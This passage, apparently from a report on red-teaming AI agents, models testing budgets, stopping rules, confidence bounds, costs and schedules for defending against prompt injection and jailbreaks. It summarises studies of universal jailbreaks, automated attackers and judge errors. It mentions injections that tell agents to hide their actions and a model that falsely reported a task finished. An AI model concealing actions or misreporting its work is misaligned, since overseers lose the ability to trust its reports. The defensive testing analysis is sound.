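Progress was also uneven across releases. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, released in June, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection test, but its scores on coding and computer-use safety tests were between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

### How long experts need

Success rates don't measure how much work it takes to design an attack. The UK AI Security Institute measured that work for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. It tested two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological weapons and similar misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to break the earlier system and more than seven hours to break the later one, about 40 times as long.

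Much of the difference arose because the expert could use a publicly known weakness against the earlier system but needed a new technique for the later one. Once somebody publishes that technique, the next attacker may again need only minutes, unless the developer fixes the weakness first.

The improvement didn't extend to all harmful content. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, contrasted five hours of work for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, with differences in ability accounting for only about 10 per cent of the variation in attack success. It attributed resistance mainly to the effort developers put into defences, so an operator shouldn't assume that a more capable model is safer.

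These measurements show that defences can improve quickly where a developer concentrates on them. But they concern users who attack a chatbot directly, so they don't measure how long an expert would need to take over an agent through a planted email. The institute also does not name the two systems, which may come from different companies.

### Why the number of weaknesses doesn't reach zero

In the earlier example where one new attack became possible each round, testing left about 100 open at any time. A simple equation gives the level for other rates. Let S be the number of weaknesses an agent has, v the number that arrive each month, and r the share of existing weaknesses that testers find and developers repair each month. Then:

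change in S per month = v − rS

When S is large, repairs outnumber arrivals and S falls. It stops falling when the two are equal:

v = rS, so S = v/r

With two arrivals a month and a removal rate of 0.5, the number settles at 2/0.5 = 4. An agent that starts with 20 weaknesses gets close to that level within six months:

| Month | Weaknesses at the start | Repaired | New | Weaknesses at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
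| 1 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 4.25 |

The fractions are averages. If testing stopped once the number of weaknesses had settled at four, the number would rise by two a month and reach 16 after six months. Halving the rate at which new weaknesses appear, for example by adding fewer tools, would make the number settle at two, the same as finding and repairing every weakness within a month. Updates can also help, because a new model may lack some of the old one's flaws. If updates removed a further 10 per cent of weaknesses each month, the number would settle at 2/0.6, or about 3.3.

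In reality, weaknesses probably arrive in batches. If 12 appear at once with a major update every six months, the number present at the start of a month still averages four, but ranges from about 12 just after the update to less than one in the sixth month. About half of the total exposure comes in the first month after the update.

The equation also shows why you can learn little about an agent's safety from a steady flow of findings. Once the number of weaknesses has settled, testers find as many each month as arrive. With v at 2, they find two a month whether r is 0.5 and the agent has four weaknesses or r is 0.1 and it has 20. Mozilla's steady count of security fixes before 2026 could likewise have meant that few weaknesses remained or that many did.

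None of the measurements on agents gives v or r, because they count successful attacks or broken scenarios instead of weaknesses. A team could estimate r by planting known flaws in a copy of its agent and recording what share its testers find in a month. But flaws that someone thought to plant are probably easier to find than the rest, so this method would tend to overestimate r and underestimate how many weaknesses remain.

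## How much effort should one round of testing get?

The stopping rule from reliability engineering is to end a campaign when another day of testing costs more than it saves. Suppose an email assistant has 20 weaknesses, and a tester finds each one at an average rate of 0.1 per day. Each find saves the company $10,000, after allowing for the chance that no attacker would have used the weakness. A tester costs $2,000 a day, so testing breaks even at one find every five days.

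If all 20 weaknesses are equally easy to find, a tester who has worked for T days finds 2·exp(−0.1T) more per day. This rate falls to 0.2 after 23 days, when two weaknesses are left. The answer changes a good deal if some weaknesses are much harder to find than others.

### Easy and hard weaknesses

A gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe unequal detection rates. It has a mean and a shape parameter, k. When k is small, many weaknesses have rates close to zero and a few easy ones account for most of the average. With a mean of 0.1, the share of weaknesses still unfound after T days is:

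(1 + 0.1T/k)^(−k)

With k at 0.5, a quarter of the weaknesses would each take one tester about 100 days or more to find. After T days, the tester finds 2(1 + 0.2T)^(−1.5) weaknesses a day, and this rate falls to 0.2 on about day 18. Under the rule, testing therefore stops five days sooner, with about nine weaknesses left instead of two.

| Spread of detection rates | Stop after | Weaknesses left |
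|---|---|---|
| All equal | 23 days | 2 |
| k = 1.44 | 23 days | 5 |
| k = 0.5 | 18 days | 9 |
| k = 0.15 | 10 days | 15 |

In all four cases, the tester is finding one weakness every five days when the campaign ends. A falling yield can therefore justify stopping, but the team cannot use it to determine whether two weaknesses remain or 15.

The values 0.15 and 1.44 are the lowest and highest that Feng and colleagues estimated for their 12 combinations of attacker, chatbot and judge, and the median was about 0.6. These figures describe how success rates varied between harmful requests, and nobody has made the same measurement for weaknesses in agents. Still, they are a reason not to assume that all weaknesses are equally easy to detect.

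Stopping with nine weaknesses left may still be the right decision. With k at 0.5, getting down to two would take another 477 days, cost about $950,000 and save about $73,000. But an attacker with the same skills and methods as the tester would need only about five days to find one of the nine. Raising that to 50 days would mean testing until day 103, which would cost about $169,000 more. This could be worthwhile for a company if $10,000 per weakness understates how much it fears a single disastrous break-in.

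### Deciding when to stop

Near the break-even point, finds are so rare that the team can easily misjudge the yield. To be 95 per cent confident that the yield has dropped below one find every five days, the team needs 15 days in a row without a find, which cost $30,000. Stopping after five days without a find costs less, but the team is more likely to stop too early, because even at twice the break-even yield, a five-day stretch has a 14 per cent chance of producing no finds.

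Yang and colleagues built stopping rules into their automated testing system. The system first checks which tools the agent has, and makes at most one light attempt at any attack that needs a missing tool. It starts with simple requests and moves on to more elaborate attacks only when the agent refuses. Once it confirms one success of a given type, such as a leaked system prompt, it stops trying for more of that type.

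Stopping the search for one type of finding after the first success avoids paying for many successful attacks on the same weakness. But one type of finding can have several causes. In the invoice example, a tester who stopped after the first success would probably have missed the memory weakness, so the team should resume testing for each type after the repair.

Automated testers can also stop before they have finished. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), four AI models each attacked the same server 100 times. The server ran three services, each with a known flaw. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite exploited all three in 85 runs, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25. In 52 of its runs, the Qwen model declared the job finished before it was. A team would need 11 runs of that model for at least a 95 per cent chance of exploiting all three flaws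 at least once, compared with two runs of the Gemini model. These models are old and the target was not an agent, but a single automated run is a small sample.

A team with a fixed number of attempts also has to decide how to divide them among scenarios. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated their shape parameter most precisely by making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. With about 800 real attempts, ten attempts at each of 80 requests gave better forecasts than 20 at each of 40 or five at each of 159. With about 8,000, the split made little difference. These results apply to measuring risk, and a team that wants to find the hardest weaknesses may need to concentrate its attempts on fewer scenarios.

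*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies which stored attack to try next when attempts are limited. Its method uses results from earlier requests to rank the attacks for later ones, and the budget includes the resources used for ranking.

### What a clean result proves

A campaign may produce no successes at all. If attempts are independent and each has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

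p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 attack attempts all fail, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below about 1 per cent. That is not very reassuring if attackers will try 1,000 times, because at a rate of 1 per cent at least one attempt would almost certainly succeed.

To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 tries below 5 per cent, the chance of success on each try (p) has to be below about one in 19,500. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 58,000 clean attempts, meaning test attacks that all fail. The team therefore needs about 58 clean attempts for every try it expects from attackers. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which averages over all possible success rates, requires only 19,000 clean attempts for a 95 per cent chance of resisting 1,000 tries. The 58,000 figure is higher because it covers the case where the true rate is near the top of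 the plausible range.

Automated attackers can make this many attempts, but their speeds differ widely. Damianakis and Psounis report that, on two graphics processors, AutoPI made about 100 attempts a minute against Claude Haiku 5.5 and PIMiner made about two. At those speeds, 58,000 attempts would take about ten hours with AutoPI and about 20 days with PIMiner.

The attempts also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve. In an equal-cost comparison, PIMiner broke no further scenarios after its 44th attempt at each. Thousands more attempts of the same kind would have enlarged the sample but added little information. The bound applies only to attackers who choose their attacks the way the testers did.

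Estimating uncertainty by drawing repeated random samples from the results, a common method, can make a clean result look more certain than it is. If every attempt failed, every sample contains only failures, so the estimated range for the success rate runs from zero to zero. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, reports an exact upper limit of 3.6 per cent in one such case.

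The same study tried to forecast results beyond 100 attempts with a version of Feng and colleagues' method that allows for unbreakable targets. The fitted curve did not match the results at 100 attempts, so the study drew no conclusions about larger numbers. Forecasting can reduce the number of attempts a team needs, but only when the curve fits the results already collected.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) suggests measuring how much effort the first successful attack takes, up to a fixed limit on attack strategies and conversation turns. It uses survival analysis, a statistical method for studying waiting times, so a scenario that nobody broke within the limit counts as not yet broken rather than safe.

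### When the attacker responds

The discussion so far has assumed that the amount of testing doesn't affect how hard attackers try. In the second half of their paper, Majumdar and Chavan model a company and an attacker who responds to its spending. The company chooses m, the rate at which it finds a weakness, and μ, the rate at which it ends a successful attack. The attacker sees both and decides how much effort to put into finding the weakness first.

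If the attacker finds weaknesses at rate x, the chance of winning the race is x/(x + m). Winning earns the attacker v a month for an average of 1/μ months. Each unit of effort costs c_A and adds r to x, so the attacker's expected profit is:

(v/μ) · x/(x + m) − (c_A/r) · x

The best x is the one at which a little more effort earns exactly what it costs. This happens when (x + m)² = θm/μ, where θ = vr/c_A measures how attractive the attack is. Substituting this into the chance of winning gives:

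chance of compromise = 1 − √(mμ/θ)

If mμ is at least θ, searching is not worthwhile, so the attacker makes no attempt. More testing can at first make an attacker search harder, but the chance of compromise still falls.

Majumdar and Chavan's numerical example starts with m and μ at 1 and θ at 4. The attack costs the company 8 units of money per unit of time. To make the numbers concrete, suppose that a unit of money is $10,000 and a unit of time is a month. The company takes a month on average to find the weakness or to end an attack, and an ongoing attack costs it $80,000 a month. The best amount of extra testing then depends on its price:

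| Cost of raising m by 1 | Best m | Chance of compromise | Spent on extra testing | Expected loss from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 1 | 50% | $0 | $40,000 |
| $15,000 | 1.78 | 33% | $11,700 | $26,700 |
| $8,000 | 4 | 0% | $24,000 | $0 |

The company should buy no extra testing if each unit costs more than $20,000, and enough to deter the attacker if each costs less than $10,000. Between those prices, it should buy some testing and accept the remaining risk. At $15,000, for instance, deterrence would cost $45,000, while buying some testing would cost $38,000, including expected losses.

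Faster repair can be a better use of the money. Suppose testing costs $15,000 per unit and the company can also raise the repair rate, μ, for $20,000 per unit. The best plan spends about $1,300 on testing and $12,700 on repair. The chance of compromise is still 33 per cent, but an attack lasts 0.6 months on average instead of one month, and the total cost falls to about $30,000.

These results depend heavily on the attacker's costs. Suppose an attacker can use the same attack on 100 companies, so each company accounts for a hundredth of the cost of finding it. θ then rises from 4 to 400. Although the threat is greater, our company should now buy no extra testing, even at $8,000 per unit, because it can no longer afford enough to win the race often. Its chance of compromise is 95 per cent. When Majumdar and Chavan made attacks very cheap in their calculations, the best plan likewise put all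 the extra money into repair.

Repairing faster helps only if damage builds up over time. An agent that sends a payment to a criminal does most of the harm in seconds, so the company would gain more from limiting how much the agent can pay without approval. The model also covers only one weakness at a time and one attacker who knows how well the company tests. Real attackers rarely know this, and deterring one does not stop another with lower costs. Majumdar and Chavan describe their numbers as illustrative, and no company could take a testing budget directly from them. The model is more useful for showing when money spent on testing would do more good elsewhere.

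### What a finding costs

Few organisations publish what they pay for testing. One published figure comes from *Render Before Reading* (2026), which evaluates a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the agent reads it. Seven experts from a specialist company spent 144 hours in total attacking agents, for about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model. The testing therefore cost about $139 an hour, $7 per strategy and $52 per successful strategy. At $7 each, the 58,000 clean attempts would cost about $400,000.

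Contests look much cheaper. Prizes came to about $2.80 per successful attack in the contest reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* and about $4.60 in Dziemian and colleagues' contest. In both, prizes averaged only about $86 per participant.

Automated testing can be cheaper still. *ASPIRE* (2026) reports costs of $0.23 to $2.00 for each confirmed vulnerability.

| Testers | Cost included | Unit counted | Cost per unit |
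|---|---|---|---|
| Seven experts | Fees | Successful strategy | $52 |
| 2025 challenge | Prizes | Successful attack | $2.80 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Prizes | Successful attack | $4.60 |
| ASPIRE | Model use | Confirmed vulnerability | $0.23–2.00 |

These prices are not directly comparable, because the targets differ and none of the prices is for a weakness that a single fix would remove. The contest figures also leave out the organisers' work and most of the participants' time. If we count only the first success against each model in each scenario, the Arena's prizes come to at least $75 per success.

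What testers find also depends on what the organiser pays for. In a contest run by Nasr and colleagues, the $200 prize for each challenge went to the person with the shortest successful prompt, and others could take it by finding a shorter one. This rewarded people for refining an attack that already worked. A company that wants to know how many different weaknesses its agent has should pay testers for finding new ones.

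Crowds may also become more expensive. Gray Swan's latest red-teaming contest offered $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times as much as the Arena, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Participants attack agents as their developers deploy them, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do the work.

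Automated attackers also have start-up costs. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that preparing PIMiner costs about $20, not counting a coding agent subscription. It estimates that attackers trained by trial and error can need 10,000 queries to the target, which would cost more than $100 for a model such as GPT-5. These sums are small compared with the cost of a week of an expert's time, so money is seldom a reason to skip automated testing altogether, although someone still has to set up the target and check the results.

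### More hours or new testers

When a tester starts finding weaknesses less often, the company can pay for more of that person's time or bring in someone else. The choice can matter a great deal because weaknesses are not all equally easy for everyone to find.

In the example with k at 0.5, the first tester stops after 18 days with about nine weaknesses left. Another 18 days would cost about $36,000 and find 2.3 more, saving $23,000. If a second tester has different skills, so that the weaknesses hard for the first are no harder than average for the second, the second would find about five of the nine in 18 days, saving about $50,000. Real testers share tools and training, so the savings from a new one should fall between $23,000 and $50,000.

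Bug bounties provide some evidence for this. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 programmes on HackerOne. The number of bugs found grew as the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. But each researcher's chance of finding a kth bug in the same programme fell roughly as k^(−1.85), which makes a tenth bug about a quarter as likely as a fifth. Rewards rose for later bugs, but not fast enough to offset the falling chance of finding one.

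Maillart and colleagues concluded that a programme should focus on recruiting new researchers rather than keeping those who have already done well. The advice is plausible, but the data don't prove it. Large, popular products may attract more researchers and also contain more bugs. The data cover only researchers who received rewards, so people who searched and found nothing would be missing. This makes the number of bugs found rise almost automatically with the number of researchers. The data also don't show how long anyone searched, and some people may have stopped after a few bugs because a newer programme offered easier money.

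*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that users of a set of hacking challenges succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time with automation and 47.6 per cent without it. Those who used only automation succeeded 76.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent for those who mixed it with manual work. However, only 3 to 5 per cent of users automated anything, and they may have been more skilled to begin with. Manual attackers did better on challenges that required reasoning about complicated details of the context.

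In Majumdar and Chavan's game, human and automated testing are interchangeable, so the company should buy only whichever finds weaknesses more cheaply. Buying only one would be a mistake if each finds weaknesses that the other tends to miss. A sensible order is to run automated attackers until they find fewer new weaknesses, then bring in experts who use different methods. That way, the company doesn't pay experts $139 an hour to find weaknesses that automated attackers could have found for a few dollars.

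### Mistakes in scoring

All these calculations assume the team knows which attacks succeeded. People can't read tens of thousands of transcripts, so automated judges do most of the scoring. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a test that reported many successful jailbreaks. When they read the replies, most were refusals that quoted the harmful request.

They show how this can happen with a judge that seems fairly good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts really succeed, and the judge flags 90 per cent of the successes but also 30 per cent of the failures. It reports 45 real successes and 285 false ones, so about six out of seven reported successes are false. Now suppose a second judge checks only those 330 attempts, and passes 85 per cent of the real successes and 10 per cent of the false ones. About 38 real and 29 false successes remain, so about 57 per cent are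 real.

The second judge has to make different mistakes from the first. Noumi and colleagues warn that two prompts given to the same model may fail on the same replies, in which case the second check adds little. As agents improve, false positives make up a larger share of the successes that the judges report. Noumi and colleagues assumed their error rates rather than measuring them, but at those rates, if only five attempts in 1,000 succeed, as with Claude Opus 4.5 in the Arena, 11 per cent of the attacks that both judges count as successful would be real.

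Judges that check an agent's actions can do much better. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), people reviewed equal numbers of reported successes and failures from each of two judges. They agreed with one judge in 94 per cent of cases and with the other in 98 per cent. Every error was a false success, so 12 per cent of the first judge's reported successes were wrong, and 4 per cent of the second's. *SynChain* (2026) found four judging errors in 100 records of agents' actions, all of them false successes. Both samples contained many real successes, though, so a larger share of the same judges' reported successes would be false on a more resistant agent.

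A judge that misses successful attacks can make a clean result meaningless, which is worse than the time wasted on false successes. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a judge missed 26 violations in a sample of 270 chatbot replies and reported ten that weren't there. The study's other figures imply about 195 real violations, so the judge missed roughly 13 per cent. If it missed them at random, raising the 58,000 clean attempts to about 67,000 would compensate. More attempts wouldn't help if the judge always overlooked one kind of attack, because every success of that kind would still go unreported.

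Some testing tools also record an attack as failed when they cannot score it, for example because the reply was cut off or a provider blocked it. Noumi and colleagues argue that successful attacks are especially likely to trigger such blocks, so the target looks safer than it is. In an early draft, Erdem mistakenly counted server errors as safety refusals after overloaded Anthropic servers cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs. Teams can avoid this by recording unscored attempts separately.

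Readers also need to know what a reported success rate includes. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe their company's automated system, which made 7,727 attempts to get harmful replies from Llama Scout in about three hours. They report an 85 per cent success rate, but in their table they class only 59.5 per cent of the attacks as full jailbreaks. The 85 per cent figure matches the share of attacks that produced a finding of any severity, including 152 rated low. They did not compare the system with human experts.

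Better scoring takes a large part of the budget. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes two automated campaigns against chatbots that cost $115.85 together and took about 15 hours. Three judges scored every reply, which accounted for 54 to 72 per cent of the spending. Human review costs far more. If an expert paid $139 an hour takes ten minutes to check each reported success, checking all 330 from Noumi and colleagues' first judge would cost about $7,600. Using the second judge to cut the list to 67 would reduce the bill to about $1,500, but the expert would never see about seven of the 45 real successes.

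## How often should testing be repeated?

A team can estimate how often to run a campaign once it knows what each campaign costs and roughly what share of the open weaknesses each one finds. Running campaigns more often costs more but shortens the time that new weaknesses stay open. If new weaknesses appear at a steady rate, a short formula gives the interval with the lowest total cost.

### The cost of waiting

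Suppose an email assistant gains v weaknesses a month. Attackers exploit each open weakness at a rate of h per month (the hazard), and each attack costs the company L. Every T months, the company runs a red-teaming campaign that costs K and finds a share q of the open weaknesses. Developers repair the weaknesses it finds at once.

A new weakness waits half an interval on average for the next campaign. That campaign misses it with a chance of 1 − q, and each miss leaves it open for another T months. The average number of misses is (1 − q)/q, so:

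average time open = T/2 + T(1 − q)/q = T(1/q − 1/2)

The company pays K/T a month for testing. It also loses hL a month for every open weakness, which gives:

cost per month = K/T + vhL·T(1/q − 1/2)

Lengthening the interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, at:

T = √(K / (vhL(1/q − 1/2)))

For example, suppose K is $40,000, v is two weaknesses a month, h is 0.02 per month and L is $500,000. If each campaign finds everything (q = 1), the best interval is two months. Each month, the company then spends $20,000 on testing and loses another $20,000 to attacks. If each campaign finds only half of the open weaknesses (q = 0.5), the best interval is about five weeks, and the total cost rises from $40,000 to about $69,000 a month.

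The formula recommends more frequent testing when each campaign is less effective, because it assumes that a weakness missed this time is as likely as any other to be found next time. But testers who always use the same methods may miss the same half of the weaknesses every time. In that case, repeated campaigns can find only the other half, which arrive at a rate of one a month, and the best interval is 2.8 months instead of 1.2. The weaknesses they miss stay open until the company hires testers with different methods.

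The exact interval matters less than one might expect. These are the monthly costs when q is 1:

| Interval | Testing | Attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 months | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 3 months | $13,300 | $30,000 | $43,300 |
| 6 months | $6,700 | $60,000 | $66,700 |
| 12 months | $3,300 | $120,000 | $123,300 |

Quarterly testing costs only 8 per cent more than the best schedule, but annual testing costs three times as much.

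Uneven spacing also adds to the cost. If the company alternates between gaps of one month and three months, it runs the same number of campaigns, but more weaknesses arrive during the long gaps. The average wait rises from 1 month to 1.25 months, which adds $5,000 a month. If developers take a month to fix each finding, the company loses another $20,000 a month, as much as it loses while waiting for evenly spaced campaigns.

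### Which inputs anyone can measure

| Input | Value in the example | How a company could estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| K, cost of a campaign | $40,000 | Invoices and staff time |
| v, new weaknesses | 2 a month | Findings per month, after several regular campaigns |
| q, share found | 1 or 0.5 | Planted flaws, or two teams testing separately |
| L, loss per attack | $500,000 | What the agent can pay, delete or reveal |
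| h, hazard | 0.02 per month | Mostly guesswork |

The cost of a campaign is the easiest of these to find out. The $40,000 in the example equals the Arena's prize money and is about twice what the seven experts in *Render Before Reading* cost.

A company can estimate v from its own results, because its testers eventually find weaknesses at the same rate as new ones arrive. If campaigns every two months find an average of five weaknesses each, v is 2.5 per month. This estimate counts only the weaknesses that the company's testers can find.

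Two teams can estimate q by testing the same version without sharing notes. If the first team finds ten weaknesses and the second finds five of them, along with some others, the second team's q is about 0.5. Both teams will tend to find the easy weaknesses, so this estimate is probably too high.

The hazard, h, is the hardest parameter to estimate. A rate of 0.02 per month means that attackers exploit about 21 per cent of open weaknesses within a year. That is slightly higher than the yearly rediscovery rate of 15 to 20 per cent that Trey Herr and his co-authors estimated for ordinary software, where most rediscoverers are researchers rather than criminals. RAND's rediscovery figure of 5.7 per cent a year would make h about 0.005 and the best interval four months. If only one in ten rediscoverers is an attacker, h could be 0.002 or less. But h could also be higher, because an email assistant's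 weaknesses may be much easier to reach than those in a browser's code.

The hazard also depends on how persistent attackers are. In a Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. The model is now old, but the figures show that repeated attempts can raise the hazard for the same agent more than tenfold.

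A company can't quickly get a good estimate of h from its own incident record. With two weaknesses open on average, a year provides 24 weakness-months of exposure. If no attack happens in that time, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that h is below about 3/24, or 0.125 per month, which is six times the value in the example. Even this limit holds only if the company would have noticed an attack, and many injections instruct the agent to hide what it did. If a hundred similar companies pooled their records from a year without attacks, they could lower the limit to about 0.00125 per month.

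### If the hazard is ten times higher or lower

Because of the square root, a tenfold change in h changes the best interval by a factor of about 3.2:

| Hazard per month | Best interval, q = 1 | Best interval, q = 0.5 | Lowest monthly cost, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 6.3 months | 3.7 months | $12,600 |
| 0.02 | 2 months | 1.2 months | $40,000 |
| 0.2 | 19 days | 11 days | $126,500 |

The same is true of v and L, since the formula uses only the product of the three. A company that overestimates its losses and underestimates the hazard by the same factor will still get the right interval.

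Suppose the company assumes a hazard of 0.02 and tests every two months. If the true hazard is 0.2, its costs will be about $93,500 a month higher than they need to be. If the true hazard is 0.002, it will waste only about $9,400 a month, mostly on unnecessary tests. A company that does not know whether its estimate is too high or too low should therefore test somewhat more often than that estimate implies.

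At the highest hazard, the best interval is 11 days, which is impractical if each campaign takes three weeks. The company could instead switch to cheaper automated tests or reduce the damage an attack can do. Suppose it limits the assistant's access so that an attack costs $125,000 instead of $500,000. At the original hazard of 0.02, the best interval then doubles to four months and the total cost halves to $20,000 a month. The limit is therefore worth $20,000 a month if it doesn't make the assistant less useful.

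At a very low hazard, the company may be better off not testing at all. In the formula, only testing removes weaknesses, but updates remove some too. Suppose they remove 10 per cent each month, so that without testing about 20 weaknesses are open and each lasts another ten months on average. If h is 0.0002, a campaign that finds all 20 prevents losses of:

20 × 10 × 0.0002 × $500,000 = $20,000

That is half the price of the campaign.

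### Continuous testing and campaigns

Continuous testing spreads the work evenly over the year instead of concentrating it in campaigns. A fair comparison gives both schedules the same total effort. Suppose testers search at random, so every hour of work has the same chance of finding any given open weakness, and continuous testing finds a new weakness two months after it appears, on average. It then finds each open weakness at a rate r of 0.5 per month. If two new weaknesses appear each month, about four are open at any time.

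Now suppose the company saves up T months of work and does it all in one short campaign. That campaign finds a share 1 − exp(−rT) of the open weaknesses. Using this share as q in the formula for the average time open gives:

| Schedule | Share found by each campaign | Average number open | Extra exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | – | 4.0 | – |
| Every month | 39% | 4.1 | 2% |
| Every 2 months | 63% | 4.3 | 8% |
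| Every 4 months | 86% | 5.3 | 31% |
| Every 6 months | 95% | 6.6 | 66% |
| Every year | 99.8% | 12.1 | 201% |

Campaigns are less efficient than continuous testing because testers spend the last days looking for weaknesses when they have already removed most of them. Short campaigns end before this happens, so they do nearly as well. Long, rare campaigns do much worse, even though each one finds nearly every weakness.

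The first three schedules differ so little that fixed costs can decide between them. Every campaign needs a contract, a safe copy of the agent and time for testers to learn how it works. In the example, an open weakness costs $10,000 a month, so testing every month instead of every two months would prevent about $2,500 of losses a month. If each campaign has a fixed cost of $10,000, the change would add $5,000 a month in fixed costs. The company should keep the longer interval unless it can get the fixed cost below about $5,000 per campaign.

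Automated testing can make the fixed cost very small. If someone has already built the test environment and a full run costs $400, the interval formula gives 0.2 months, or about six days, assuming the run finds everything. In practice it will miss some weaknesses, and running it more often won't help with those its methods cannot find.

Continuous testing mainly helps with weaknesses that are easy to find. Suppose it finds one weakness after half a month on average and another after ten months. If the company instead puts the same effort into campaigns every two months, the easy weakness stays open for just over a month, about twice as long, while the hard one still stays open for about ten months. Attackers are also likely to find the easy weaknesses first, which is a good reason to run cheap automated attacks continuously and leave the harder search to occasional expert campaigns.

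Automated and expert testing affect each other's schedules. If automated runs promptly catch half of the new weaknesses, experts have only one a month left to find, and the best interval between their $40,000 campaigns increases from 2 to 2.8 months. It could increase further, because the weaknesses that automated attackers miss are probably harder for criminals to find too.

### Testing when the agent changes

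Suppose again that a major update every six months introduces 12 weaknesses. A company that tests every two months, regardless of release dates, will take a month on average to find each batch. Over six months it will lose $120,000 to attacks and spend $120,000 on three campaigns. If it instead runs one campaign right after the update and repairs everything within a week, it will lose about $30,000 and spend $40,000. Testing before the release would also avoid the $30,000 loss, but it would delay the release.

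If the campaign finds only half of the 12, the company should run a second campaign straight away rather than wait for the next update. The second campaign would find about three of the remaining six. Leaving those three open for six months would cost about $180,000, more than four times the price of the campaign.

Developers may edit an agent's system prompt every day, and paying experts to test it after each edit would be too expensive. A company can rerun its regression suite and a short automated attack after small edits, and reserve expert red-teaming campaigns for changes to the model, tools or permissions. It can also release changes together, so that four new tools need one campaign instead of the four they might need if released a month apart.

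New attack techniques can expose weaknesses in an agent even if nobody has changed it. A company can also test when a new technique is published, but criminals may use the technique before then, so scheduled tests are still necessary.

Testing after changes allows the scheduled tests to be further apart. Suppose that, of the two weaknesses that appear each month, an average of 1.5 come with changes the company can see, and that it finds these by testing after each change. That leaves the scheduled campaigns only 0.5 a month to find. With the other inputs unchanged, the best interval between campaigns rises from two months to four.

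### Rules for AI models and agents

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines scheduled tests with tests after changes. Developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow the text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The code's drafters expected the text to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

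Developers who sign the code agree to carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a model and to send regulators an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as an approved reference model. In between, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a date, a stage of development or an increase in computing power.

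Developers also have to update the report when something seriously undermines their case that the risk is acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools, a serious incident, a near miss and better methods of testing. If they changed the model deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

These triggers cover most of the ways weaknesses arise. But the measure that sets the six-month limit includes no reason for choosing six months over three or twelve. The code also covers large-scale risks from models and explicitly excludes AI systems built on them, so it contains no guidance on how often a company should red-team its own email assistant.

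Government guidance for companies that run agents is less specific. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, recommends "regular" penetration tests (in which hired experts try to break into a system) and red-team exercises aimed at how agents behave, but it doesn't define "regular". It also advises operators to evaluate agents continuously and use the results to decide when to give them more or less freedom.

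In the United States, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises organisations to have both people and AI systems red-team the controls on highly capable agents before relying on them. It doesn't specify how often to repeat the test. CAISI, the NIST centre that helped analyse the Arena's results, argues that security tests must keep changing because attackers do, and supports contests for this reason, but it doesn't propose a schedule either. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and invited comments until 18 December. A shared catalogue would help testers keep their attacks up to date, however often they test.

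### Rules for payment cards and banks

Older security rules do set intervals for testing. Companies that handle payment cards follow a standard called PCI DSS. It requires them to test their defences from inside the network at least every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change, according to WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*, an unofficial copy of the requirement. WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed* gives the same schedule for testing from outside.

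Some tests are more frequent. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* requires service providers that keep card data on a separate part of their network to test that separation every six months and after any change to it. The Council says this ensures the separation stays effective, particularly in networks that are complex or change often. Companies must also scan for known vulnerabilities at least every three months, according to Tenable's *PCI DSS v4.0 Overview*.

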